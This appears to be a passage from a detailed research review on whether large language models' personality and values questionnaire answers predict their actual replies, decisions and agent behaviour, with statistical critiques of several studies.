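Alpha can be this high just because a model tends to agree with whatever it reads. Such a model will give consistent answers to any set of statements that all count in the same direction. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 personality and risk measures. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between .85 and .96. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items fell to about zero.

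Contreras reverse-keyed about half of the statements to prevent this problem, but it returned when the factor analysis regrouped them. In the final questionnaire, agreeing with any guardedness, boldness or verbosity item raises the score for that trait, while agreeing with any responsiveness or deference item lowers it. A model that answered "Strongly Agree" to every item would therefore score as extremely guarded, bold and verbose, and not at all responsive or deferential.

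The scores contain some evidence of such a habit. Among the ten pairs of factors, three had sizable correlations across models: responsiveness with boldness (−.63), deference with guardedness (−.64), and responsiveness with deference (.43). A general tendency to agree or disagree would make the first two correlations negative and the third positive, as they are. But it would also produce sizable correlations in the other seven pairs, which were all weak, so it can't be the whole explanation. Contreras accepts that agreement bias may have inflated the consistency.

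The scenarios give another reason for doubt. If the statements and scenarios on a theme measure the same tendency, models that score high on one should score high on the other, but the average correlation between them was −.07. The statements measure something consistently, but it doesn't show up when a model has to choose between concrete replies.

### Rating what the models wrote

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 casual prompts, four for each factor. In one, the user plans to boil an expensive dry-aged steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. Another asks when the Roman Empire fell, which a verbose model could answer at unnecessary length. Every model answered each prompt five times, producing 2,500 replies in total.

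A group of 151 people recruited online read 300 of these replies and gave 906 ratings. Each rating covered five statements, one per factor, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked" for guardedness. Three of the 25 models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also rated the full set of replies on the same statements, but none rated models from its own company. Contreras also had a program count words, exclamation marks, disclaimers and other features that require no judgment.

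People often disagreed about a single reply, but each model's average over its ratings (typically 37) was more reliable. These averages correlated with the judges' averages at .51 across the five factors, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .28 to .66. The ratings therefore contain information about how the models differ, and a good questionnaire could have predicted some of those differences. It probably wouldn't have reached .51, though, because the people and the judges were rating replies to the same prompts.

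The self-reports did much worse:

| Factor | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 | .71 |

The average is .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. People's descriptions of themselves correlate at about .36 with descriptions of them by others, although those others have usually seen more of the person than a few short replies.

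Contreras concludes that the gap "cannot be attributed to borrowed human trait vocabulary". That is right for this questionnaire, which borrowed none. But items written about chatbots may still not measure what their factor's name suggests, and a bias toward agreeing would distort the new scores as easily as the old ones.

### Verbosity, the partial exception

Verbosity is the only factor with a sizable correlation, and the correction for unreliability makes it look much better. The attenuation formula gives the highest correlation that two imperfect measures can show. The self-report score has a reliability of .994 and the human rating .31, so the ceiling is

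√(.994 × .31) = .56

Correcting for noise in the ratings raises the observed correlation from .40 to .71 (.40 ÷ .56). Taken at face value, the corrected figure means that models' questionnaire scores predict fairly well how wordy people will find them.

The corrected correlation of .71 is much less certain than it appears, because the reliability of .31 used to calculate it was estimated from a small sample. If the true reliability were .50, the same observed correlation would give a corrected value of only .57.

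The correlation also depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano described itself as by far the least verbose, 3.7 standard deviations below average, and people also rated it the least verbose. Self-report succeeded here, but this is a single case. The standardized scores that Contreras lists for each model give a correlation of .35 across all 25 models, slightly below the reported .40, and about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. Contreras's own check, which left out one developer at a time, gave correlations between .20 and .47.

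Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). It predicted phrases that offer further help, such as "let me know", somewhat better (.35), which makes sense because the scale has several items about such offers and none simply about length. Two of its items are about softening criticism, which has little to do with wordiness.

### Guardedness, the most informative failure

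Guardedness should have been the easiest factor to predict, because it had the most reliable human ratings and the closest agreement between people and judges (.63). Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation of −.14. Correcting for noise gives −.18, which is still in the wrong direction.

Gemini 3.1 Flash, for example, had the highest self-reported guardedness of all 25 models, averaging 4.67 out of 5. Human raters placed it 1.4 standard deviations below average, making it the second least guarded. They rated only eight replies, but that is unlikely to have caused an error large enough to make the most guarded model look like the second least guarded.

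For a single factor, a correlation of −.14 across 25 models has a confidence interval from about −.51 to .27 by the standard formula. This interval excludes the human benchmark of .36, but not the lower one of .20 for laboratory tasks. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats the models as independent and several are related models from one company. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

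Another possible explanation for the failure is that most of the items don't measure what the raters judged. Only six of the 16 are about refusing or being wary of requests. Most of the rest are about being impersonal or neutral, such as preferring a functional tone to a personable one. One item counts spending more time on likely outcomes than on what could go wrong in rare cases as guarded, though it suggests less caution. The raters judged whether the model held back from answering, and an impersonal model can still answer everything.

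The choice of prompts may also matter. On the four prompts written to test guardedness, which include a request for a realistic scene about getting a fake driver's license, the correlation with human ratings was .35. This is only a hint, because the interval runs from −.05 to .62 and the result isn't statistically significant after correction for testing five factors. But it is plausible, since a question about when the Roman Empire fell is unlikely to show how guarded a model is.

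Models may also be able to predict their refusals better than their answers to a general questionnaire suggest. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a test in which a model predicts whether it will refuse a request, then receives that request in a new conversation. Among well-calibrated models, high-confidence predictions were almost always right. These predictions concern a single request, so they are much closer to the behavior than answers to a general item such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse".

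### Judges that agree with the models

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but at only .18 with the human ratings. Someone who checked the scale only against model judges, which is cheaper and increasingly common, would have concluded that it worked.

Contreras suggests that the judges and the models describing themselves may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, one that people don't fully share. Judges do have biases of this general kind, since their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people's ratings. But length doesn't explain the result for responsiveness, because the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to .67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

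The difference between .53 and .18 is barely statistically significant (p = .042) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. The comparison also favors the judges, who rated all 100 replies from most models, while people saw between 7 and 19 per model. Seeing fewer replies makes the human ratings noisier, which tends to lower their correlations. Correcting for this unreliability raises the human figure from .18 to .26.

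Contreras also tested whether the judges and the self-reports must share something that people don't see. Suppose that a single quality, real responsiveness, is all that connects the three measures, and that each has a positive correlation with it: *a* for self-reports, *b* for judges and *c* for people. Self-reports and people should then correlate at *a* × *c*. Multiplying the other two correlations gives

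(*a* × *b*) × (*b* × *c*) = *a* × *c* × *b*²

If one quality explains all three correlations, and self-reports, judges and people correlate with it at *a*, *b* and *c*, then the correlation between self-reports and people should be *a* × *c*. The product of the other two correlations is *a* × *b*² × *c*, which can't be larger because *b*² is at most 1. Those correlations are .53 and .59, so the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least about .32, calculated from the unrounded values. The observed correlation is .18, which is lower, as it would be if judges and self-reports shared another influence. But the interval for the difference runs from −.36 to .07, so data from 25 models can't rule out the single-quality explanation.

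An earlier version of the paper did rule it out, and also reported a positive correlation for guardedness. Contreras then found that the factor scores had averaged items that ran in opposite directions. Correcting this removed the guardedness result and reduced the responsiveness result to a suggestive pattern. The weak overall link between self-reports and human ratings remained.

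## Profiles and answers to real users' questions

Contreras had people judge what the models wrote, and their judgments were noisy. In a study first posted in September 2025 and since revised, researchers at Seoul National University instead measured how likely each of eight models was to produce each reply in a fixed set of replies to real users' questions. A model's preferences among the replies gave it a second profile, which agreed only slightly with the one from its questionnaires.

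The method requires access to a model's probabilities, so the researchers used open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. Each model answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a ten-item short version. Each also answered a 40-item and a 21-item questionnaire about values, the things a person considers important in life. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, including power, tradition and benevolence.

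### Replies that agreeable people identify with

The replies came from an earlier project, *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, a Reddit forum or the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. 681 people filled in short questionnaires about their personality and values and rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. A reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people identified with it more than disagreeable people did, regardless of its content. The project used this method instead of asking people to label replies as agreeable or anxious because such labels tend to reflect the labelers' stereotypes.

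The later study required a correlation of at least .30, which left 228 links between a reply and a Big Five trait and 286 between a reply and a value. Some of these links must be accidental, because with 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a trait or value passes the threshold about 2 percent of the time. The study checked 520 replies against 15 traits and values, so chance could account for up to about 170 of the 514 links.

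Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to an unreliable friend. Reply A, linked to agreeableness, favors lending it. Reply B, linked to conscientiousness, suggests agreeing on a repayment plan first. The researchers score each reply separately. They feed the model the question followed by the reply, read off the probability it gave to each successive piece of the reply, and add up the logarithms of those probabilities. If the totals are −150 for A and −160 for B, the model was e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to write exactly A as exactly B. The −150 counts toward the agreeableness score and the −160 toward the conscientiousness score. Each trait's score is the average of the totals for its linked replies, first within each question and then across questions. A score closer to zero is higher.

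One weakness is that different traits are scored on different questions, 53 for agreeableness and only five for neuroticism. If those five happen to have long replies, neuroticism will look improbable in every model, because each extra word lowers the total.

### Agreement over five traits

The researchers ranked the traits within each profile and averaged the rank correlations over the eight models:

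| Profiles compared | Big Five | Ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaire | .77 | .74 |
| Replies and longer questionnaire | .26 | .31 |
| Replies and shorter questionnaire | .11 | .28 |

The results of the two questionnaires matched each other more closely than they matched the replies in seven of the eight models for the Big Five (p = .016) and in all eight for values (p = .004). For the Big Five, this is partly to be expected, because the ten-item questionnaire is a shortened form of the other one.

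A rank correlation over five traits is also very coarse. If d is the difference between a trait's positions in the two rankings, then without ties

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 20

Swapping two neighboring traits lowers the correlation from 1 to .90, and a random order gives .70 or more about 12 percent of the time. One trait can also account for much of the correlation. All eight models scored lowest on neuroticism on the 44-item questionnaire, and for six of them it also ranked last in their replies. When one trait comes last in both rankings and the other four are in random order, the correlation averages .50.

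The researchers' scores for each model give correlations between the 44-item questionnaire and the replies that range from −.50 to .90. Without neuroticism, the average correlation over the eight models is about zero, so the order of the other four traits on the questionnaire did not predict their order in the replies. The small agreement in the table comes entirely from models that describe themselves as calm and also give anxious replies a low probability, which was measured with five questions.

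### Items that reveal what they measure

The questionnaire item "has a forgiving nature" obviously measures agreeableness, because it contains the word "forgiving." It is much harder to tell what a reply measures when a user asks whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly film outing with a friend. The researchers think this difference explains the gap. In their view, a model recognizes the trait behind an item and answers all the items for that trait alike, in the way that suits a well-behaved assistant.

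The models answered the questionnaires consistently. On the 44-item questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained an average of 49 percent of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 9 percent expected by chance. In the replies to users' questions, the trait explained no more of the variation than expected by chance. The questionnaires may have been in the training data, which could have made the models' answers to them more consistent. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this problem in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*.

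To test recognition directly, the researchers showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds every true match and makes no false ones. The average was .83 for the 44-item Big Five questionnaire, .69 for the longer values questionnaire and .09 for the replies. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because true matches are much rarer among the replies. A model that always answered "yes" would score .33 on the Big Five items and about .12 on the replies. The models still did much better than that on the items, but no better on the replies.

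Recognizing a trait may not change how a model answers, so the researchers also rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to describe a trait without naming it. "Tends to be disorganized", for example, became an item about hunting for keys and paperwork nearly every morning. For the Big Five, recognition fell from .85 to .68 across all eight models, and the variation explained by the trait fell from 49 to 24 percent. Agreement with the replies rose from .26 to .46. The changes for values were smaller. The variation explained fell from 53 to 43 percent, a change that was not significant, and agreement rose from .31 to .42.

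This is good evidence that obvious wording makes Big Five answers look more consistent than they otherwise would. But the new items, unlike the old ones, describe narrow habits instead of general tendencies, and people might also answer such items less consistently. Some of the new items fit a language model badly, such as those about a clenched jaw and sleeping soundly before an exam. The higher agreement of .46 is also no more than we would expect if the profiles agreed only in ranking neuroticism last.

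Instruction tuning seems to affect questionnaire answers and replies to users' questions differently. Four models were each scored before and after tuning on benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness. Questionnaire scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while scores from the replies rose in seven and fell in five.

### Personas that change the answers

Personas widened the gap between the questionnaire results and the replies. The researchers told seven of the models to think and talk like a man or a woman, a younger or older person, someone on the political left or right, or someone with or without a university education. They then compared the resulting changes in values with differences among 37,398 people in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions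 and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity averaged .60 for the 40-item values questionnaire and −.03 for the replies.

The changes in the replies follow a pattern, although the researchers describe them as incoherent. The similarity was −.59 for the male persona and .62 for the female one, and −.69 for the right-wing persona and .65 for the left-wing one. Men and women together make up the whole survey sample, so their differences from its average point in exactly opposite directions. If both personas had changed the replies in the same way, their scores would be about equal in size and opposite in sign, as they are here. Giving the models any persona may have changed the replies, with the choice of persona making little difference. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one would remove this shared effect.

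Either way, the replies didn't reproduce human differences between these groups as the questionnaire answers did. The survey has no Big Five questionnaire, so the result applies only to values.

### The same replies in people

If people's own questionnaire scores didn't predict which replies they identified with, there would be little reason to expect a better result from models. The researchers tested this in 559 of the original raters, using links between replies and traits derived only from other raters. People did identify more with replies that matched their profile, for both values and Big Five traits (p = .001 for each). The effects were tiny, with partial correlations of .060 for values and .034 for traits, but they are for single ratings of single replies, which are bound to be noisy.

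A second check tested whether people gave similar ratings to replies linked to the same value, a consistency that the models' replies lacked. They did, with values explaining 8.4 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.3 percent by chance. Big Five traits explained 3.2 percent, which was not significantly above chance. Because this method can detect values in people, its failure to find them in models is informative. Its failure to find Big Five traits in models is much less informative, since it doesn't clearly find them in people either.

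### Fixed replies and free writing

These results arguably don't measure behavior, because a model might assign all five replies a low probability and write something quite different. The researchers accept that their measure lies somewhere between a questionnaire and free writing. To check how far the fixed replies were from what the models would write, they had each model write ten replies of its own to every question, then ranked these together with the five fixed ones by probability. The most probable fixed reply had a median rank of fourth out of 15.

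The researchers conclude that the fixed replies fall within the normal range of what the models write, but the results varied a great deal between models. In four of the models, the most probable fixed reply typically ranked above all ten of the model's own replies. In both Gemma models its median rank was 11th, so for at least half of the questions, all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any of the fixed ones. The Gemma profiles therefore describe preferences among replies that these models would rarely write.

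A short reply can be more probable than a long one regardless of content, so the researchers also scored each piece of text by its average instead of its total. Agreement with the two Big Five questionnaires was then .17 and .14, about as low as before. For values, it fell from .31 and .28 to −.04 and −.16. The gap between questionnaire scores and replies therefore doesn't depend on the scoring rule, though some of the original agreement on values apparently did. It remains untested whether a model that describes itself as agreeable gives more agreeable advice in its own words.

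### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, did let the models write freely, though they studied prejudice and moral values instead of personality. They gave 17 models, without personas, a questionnaire on each of three topics and a matching everyday task:

- **Sexism:** The models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with the same ages and occupations. The score measured how much more often letters for men used words about leadership and talent, and letters for women used words about warmth and hard work.
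- **Racism:** The models recommended neighborhoods to people moving to a large US city who said they were white or Black. The score was the difference in how well off the recommended neighborhoods were.
- **Morality:** The models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favored care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

Questionnaire scores had weak or negative correlations with task results on all three topics. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show the most bias in the task. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The explanation for the Big Five results is similar, since it also depends on the model noticing what an item is about.

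As with the two Big Five questionnaires, the test scores correlated more strongly with each other than with behavior. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), as people do. But the answers were sometimes very unstable. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 percent of the sexism items.

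The tasks have problems too. The list of "warm" words for the reference letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man would use either "him" or "his", so it will score as warmer even if the two letters are otherwise identical. This raises every model's sexism score by an amount that depends on how often the model uses pronouns.

The negative correlation for racism may reflect the models' size more than their attitudes. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the difference between neighborhoods recommended to white and Black users grew steadily from 0.86 in the smallest model to 3.21 in the largest. In the smallest Gemma model, the difference was almost zero (0.01). A model can't steer people to richer or poorer neighborhoods without information about which are which, and larger models probably have more of that information. They may also be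 better at recognizing and rejecting racist statements. If so, larger models would have lower racism scores and more biased recommendations, and the correlation across models would be negative even if the questionnaire predicted behavior fairly well among models of the same size.

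## Everyday decisions and agent tasks

Questionnaire items describe habits in general terms and leave out the details that make real decisions hard. Several studies have added those details by turning each item into a situation and asking the model to choose. To test a model's answer that it thinks before acting, for example, researchers can check how it responds to a user who has five minutes left to book a cheap trip.

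### Statements turned into situations

One of the first attempts, by Ai, He and colleagues (2024) in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, used 180 statements from three personality questionnaires. For each statement, 16 people described a situation from their own lives, one action that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. The researchers condensed the 16 accounts into one. The models rated from 1 to 7 how well each statement applied to them, and then rated on a similar scale which of the two actions applied to them.

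Five models answered the questionnaire consistently enough to compare with people. The average rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was .78 for people and .22 for the models, though GPT-4's was .56. The two ratings were within one point of each other for 85 percent of the pairs in people, 79 percent in GPT-4, and 47 to 53 percent in the other four models. Picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random would give 39 percent.

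Many of the situations add little to the original statement. For example, "You shirk your duties" becomes a choice between taking responsibility and shirking it when someone points out a mistake. A model that rates which of these applies to it is still describing itself. The weaker models' correlations may therefore be low because they struggled with the rating scales, not because they would act differently from what they say.

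In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues instead asked models for advice, using situational judgment tests, which present a realistic scenario and several possible responses. Psychologists like these tests partly because they are harder to fake than ordinary questionnaires, according to *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024).

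The researchers reworded 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as recommendations. For example, a statement about putting oneself in others' shoes became one about advising people to do so. Gemini 3 wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, and 2,262 of them passed a check by three people. Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times. The models had to recommend exactly one of two actions in no more than two sentences, because most otherwise said that both were possible. Ten people also chose the action they preferred. In one dilemma, a user is considering a cheap trip but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking.

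The models also rated their agreement with the 155 statements. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' advice only on dilemmas where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, since a model might reasonably depart from its usual tendency when one action is clearly wrong. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

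This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't correspond to choosing the impulsive action half of the time. A model can also say that people should usually think first and still advise quick action in dilemmas written to make quick action attractive. The stronger evidence against the questionnaire is that models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice.

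But the models also gave very similar advice, which made them hard to rank. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, an average of at least 83 percent of answers from ten model families favored the same action.

### Eleven tasks tried on people first

A questionnaire might also fail to predict a model's decision because the decision is unrelated to the trait, even in people. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, tried to rule this out by testing their decision tasks on people first. They used the BFI-2, a newer version of the Big Five Inventory that divides each trait into three narrower facets, such as anxiety, depression and volatility for neuroticism.

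The researchers wrote a short situation for a facet and gave it to Chinese-speaking participants who also filled in the questionnaire. If the participants' decisions didn't correlate significantly with their questionnaire scores, the researchers rewrote the task and tried again. After three rounds, they had working tasks for 11 of the 15 facets. The correlations ranged from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness and averaged .37.

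In the task for aesthetic sensitivity, a facet of openness, the participant is buying a cup for an office desk. The plain metal version costs 99 points and works perfectly. An "Artistic Upgrade Pack" would add a painting, a line of poetry or music without making the cup more useful. The participant states the most they would pay for the upgrade, from 0 to 99 points, then explains the decision in about 50 words.

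GPT-5.4 scores the number and explanation in each response from 1 to 5. Its scores were within one level of human raters' for 98.5 percent of 200 responses. The researchers then convert GPT-5.4's scores to the questionnaire's scale by matching percentiles. For example, if 20 percent of its scores on a task are 1, they replace each 1 with the average questionnaire score of the 20 percent of people who scored lowest on that facet.

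The human correlations are probably too high. With 94 participants, a correlation has to be at least about .20 to be significant. The procedure replaced tasks that fell below that level, which favored tasks whose correlations were raised by chance over those whose correlations were lowered by it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing the final tasks on new participants. The written explanations may also have raised the correlations, because someone who writes that beauty matters to them in daily life is describing their personality much as they would on a questionnaire.

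### Measuring the gap

For each model, the researchers compare the questionnaire score with the score from the decision tasks:

gap = average over the five traits of (reported score − enacted score)²

Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no assigned persona, had these scores:

| Trait | Reported | Enacted | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.58 | 3.19 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 4.08 | 3.79 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
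| Conscientiousness | 3.92 | 2.61 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| Neuroticism | 2.22 | 2.93 | −0.71 | 0.50 |
| Openness | 4.25 | 4.27 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The squares add up to about 2.46, so the gap is 2.46 ÷ 5, or .49. Conscientiousness accounts for 70 percent of it. The published figure is slightly higher, at .505, because the researchers calculate the gap for each of three runs and then average the three results, so chance differences between runs don't cancel out.

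The human value is .445, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two thirds of a point (√.445 = .67). It must be an average of each person's gap, because the group's average reported and enacted scores are almost identical and would give a gap of only .014.

It helps to know what the gap would be if people's decisions were unrelated to their questionnaires. When the two sets of scores have the same average and spread,

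expected gap = 2 × variance × (1 − r)

In the human data, the correlation between questionnaire scores and decisions was between .38 and .56 for the five traits. If it is about .45 overall, a gap of .445 implies a variance of about .40. Pairing each person's questionnaire with a stranger's decisions would reduce the correlation to roughly zero and widen the gap to about .81.

Five of the 14 models did worse than that, mainly because their self-reported scores were extreme. MiniMax-M2.5 was the worst at 2.170. GLM-5's self-reported scores were 1.08 for neuroticism and 4.97 for conscientiousness, on a 1 to 5 scale. Its enacted scores could hardly have been as extreme, because even the calmest decisions get only the average score of the calmest group of people.

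### A low gap without a personality

The Qwen3 family covers almost the whole range of results:

| Model | Agreeableness: reported, enacted | Conscientiousness: reported, enacted | Neuroticism: reported, enacted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.00, 2.96 | 3.00, 2.82 | 3.00, 2.49 | .189 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.50, 3.95 | 3.50, 3.25 | 2.67, 2.97 | .234 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.33, 3.75 | 4.05, 3.53 | 2.03, 3.56 | .849 |
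| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 4.61, 3.28 | 4.61, 3.02 | 1.44, 3.23 | 1.541 |

Larger models' questionnaire answers describe them as more agreeable, conscientious and calm. Their decisions don't show the same trend, so the gap between answers and decisions grows mainly because the answers become more flattering. The models also differ in training and in whether they reason before answering, so size may not be the cause.

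The smallest model has the lowest gap of all 14, less than half the human value. Yang and colleagues warn against reading this as consistency, because its scores are close to the midpoint of the scale. Suppose that a model answers 3 to every questionnaire item. Reverse-keyed items also score 3, so it gets exactly 3 on every trait. If its decisions happen to match the average person's, its gap is

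(.28² + .50² + .01² + .11² + .80²) ÷ 5 = .196

This is almost the same as the small model's .189. A model that ignores the questionnaire and makes average decisions would therefore seem more consistent than most people.

The gap measures how far apart the two scores are, not whether models that score higher on the questionnaire also show more of the trait on the tasks. Across the 14 models, the scores listed by Yang and colleagues give correlations between questionnaire and task of .45 for conscientiousness, .07 for openness, −.10 for agreeableness, −.16 for extraversion and −.42 for neuroticism. These average about zero. With 14 models, a correlation would have to reach .53 to be significant, and none does. Even for conscientiousness, which has the highest correlation, the questionnaire doesn't clearly identify which models show more of the trait on these tasks.

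### Assigned traits and reminders

Yang and colleagues also gave the models personas that should score 4 or 2 on one trait. On average across the models, questionnaire scores missed the target by 0.44 points and decisions missed it by 0.59. Decisions were further off in 12 of the 14 models. The difference was large in some models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose questionnaire scores missed by 0.12 points and whose decisions missed by 0.55.

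The personas still affected decisions considerably. A model that ignored its persona and always scored somewhere between 2 and 4 would miss the two targets by an average of one point, and every model did better than that. This effect on behavior is much stronger than the one Han and colleagues found with an agreeable or self-disciplined persona. It may be stronger because each of these tasks targets a particular facet of the assigned trait, and because GPT-5.4 also scores the explanation, where a model can show that it is in character whatever number it chose.

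To reduce the gap, the researchers had models answer three questions before deciding: what their personality traits are, which of these the situation involves, and how to act consistently with them. The average gap fell by 21 percent, from 1.130 to .892, and the gap narrowed in 12 of 13 models. In a comparison on seven models, just reminding the model of its persona reduced the gap about four fifths as much, while asking it to reason step by step didn't help on average. The method may therefore work mostly by reminding the model of its personality description.

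The effect on any one model is uncertain because this experiment used a single run. GPT-4o's gap fell from .551 to .394 with the prompt, but in the main experiment its gap was .283 without it.

Giving the questionnaire and the tasks in the same conversation had a larger effect, cutting the average gap across seven models from .890 to .419 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.834 to .350. This fits Kocielnik and colleagues' evidence that models adjust their behavior to answers they can see.

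### Agents with an assigned personality

Each of these decisions takes a model one or two answers. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so a small tendency could grow or disappear. Most studies of personality in agents assign a trait and observe the result without measuring each agent's questionnaire score.

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) made whole teams of agents disagreeable with prompts such as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". They relied on Serapio-García and colleagues for evidence that such adjectives change a model's personality. The teams argued more, and among GPT-4o agents the share of disagreements in their communication rose from zero to 45 percent.

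The arguments hurt performance more in some tasks than in others. When five agents developed research ideas together, the number of milestones they reached fell from 10.5 to 3.5 for GPT-4o, from 17.0 to 11.8 for Grok-3 and from 9.7 to 5.8 for DeepSeek V3.1, but didn't fall for Claude Sonnet 4. When three agents wrote software, only Grok-3 did significantly worse. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that arguments matter less in coding because code has to satisfy formal rules. But there were only five coding tasks, and GPT-4o reached 13 percent fewer milestones and DeepSeek 18 percent fewer, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

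It is also uncertain how much of the damage comes from the trait itself. An agent told that it is "very uncooperative" may just be following an instruction not to cooperate. When the researchers described low agreeableness in more neutral words, the effects were smaller and varied between models.

Assigned traits can have more orderly effects when the prompt is less loaded. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents without tools repeatedly chose a location while under threat from a predator. Their willingness to take risks closely followed the level set by the persona, with a rank correlation of .88 for Big Five descriptions and about .92 for descriptions of risk-taking. The Big Five descriptions produced a narrower range of risk-taking and unintentionally changed how the agents learned from experience.

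In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), agents with assigned Big Five traits evaluated another AI system. More agreeable agents gained more trust in it (a correlation of .75) and more neurotic ones had higher peaks of frustration (.76), but extraversion was barely related to engagement (.06). These are measures of the emotions the agents expressed, so the correlations don't show that the agents went about the evaluation differently.

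Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave three models personas that specified a gender, origin, religion or profession rather than a personality trait, then tested them on household planning, online shopping, a card game, operating-system commands and database queries. The largest change was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's win rate fell from 71 to 45 percent when its persona was a person from Africa. The results for database queries hardly changed.

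Cao and colleagues attribute such changes to stereotypes. However, they assigned the persona in an extra exchange at the start of the conversation, which the comparison runs lacked. In the card game, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B did worse with all six racial and geographic personas, including "White" and "from Europe", so the extra exchange itself may have caused some of the decline. Adding a neutral exchange of the same length to the comparison runs would have tested this.

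No one seems to have published an experiment in which persona-prompted agents complete a questionnaire and then a multi-step task with tools. Such an experiment could show whether, among agents with the same persona, those with lower agreeableness scores are the ones that disrupt their team.

### Questionnaire scores and agents at work

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether native personality scores predict behavior. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, they compared models' Big Five scores with existing records of agents working on tasks such as fixing software, using websites and answering research questions. They analyzed 27,803 runs by 80 models, measuring which kinds of steps the agent took in each run, in what order, and which kinds of words it used. They then subtracted the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software that connects a model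 to its tools.

The researchers kept 79 of 318 measures because they were stable within a task, similar across tasks and different between models. The models therefore had lasting habits that a questionnaire could in principle have predicted. Factor analysis reduced the measures to six factors, and the researchers matched four of these with Big Five traits.

None of the matched pairs correlated significantly. The correlation was .12 between conscientiousness and being "planful", .07 between extraversion and being "energetic", and −.20 between agreeableness and being "responsible". The average absolute correlation over all 30 combinations of traits and factors was .11. The published significance levels imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores. With that many models, unrelated scores would give an average of about .10.

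These results make a strong link unlikely but do not rule out a weak one. The 95 percent confidence interval for conscientiousness and planfulness runs from about −.13 to .35, which includes .20, the typical value for people on laboratory tasks.

Some of the behavioral measures also match their traits only loosely. An agent counts as responsible if it uses words like "we", "you" and "please", and as energetic if it cheerfully narrates what it is checking. An agreeable agent has little reason to say "please" while running commands. Planfulness is closer to its trait because it measures how regularly an agent states what it will do next. It was also the only factor associated with greater success on the tasks (.38).

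But the measure of planning also has problems. GPT-OSS-120B labeled the steps, and its labels for planning agreed poorly with a person's on a sample of 56 steps (a kappa of .22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Averaging over hundreds of runs per model largely cancels out random errors, but not systematic ones. The labels also depend on how much of an agent's reasoning appears in the records, so models will seem to plan less than they do if the company withholds their reasoning. This may be one reason why almost every OpenAI model scored below average.

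## Cooperation games and negotiation

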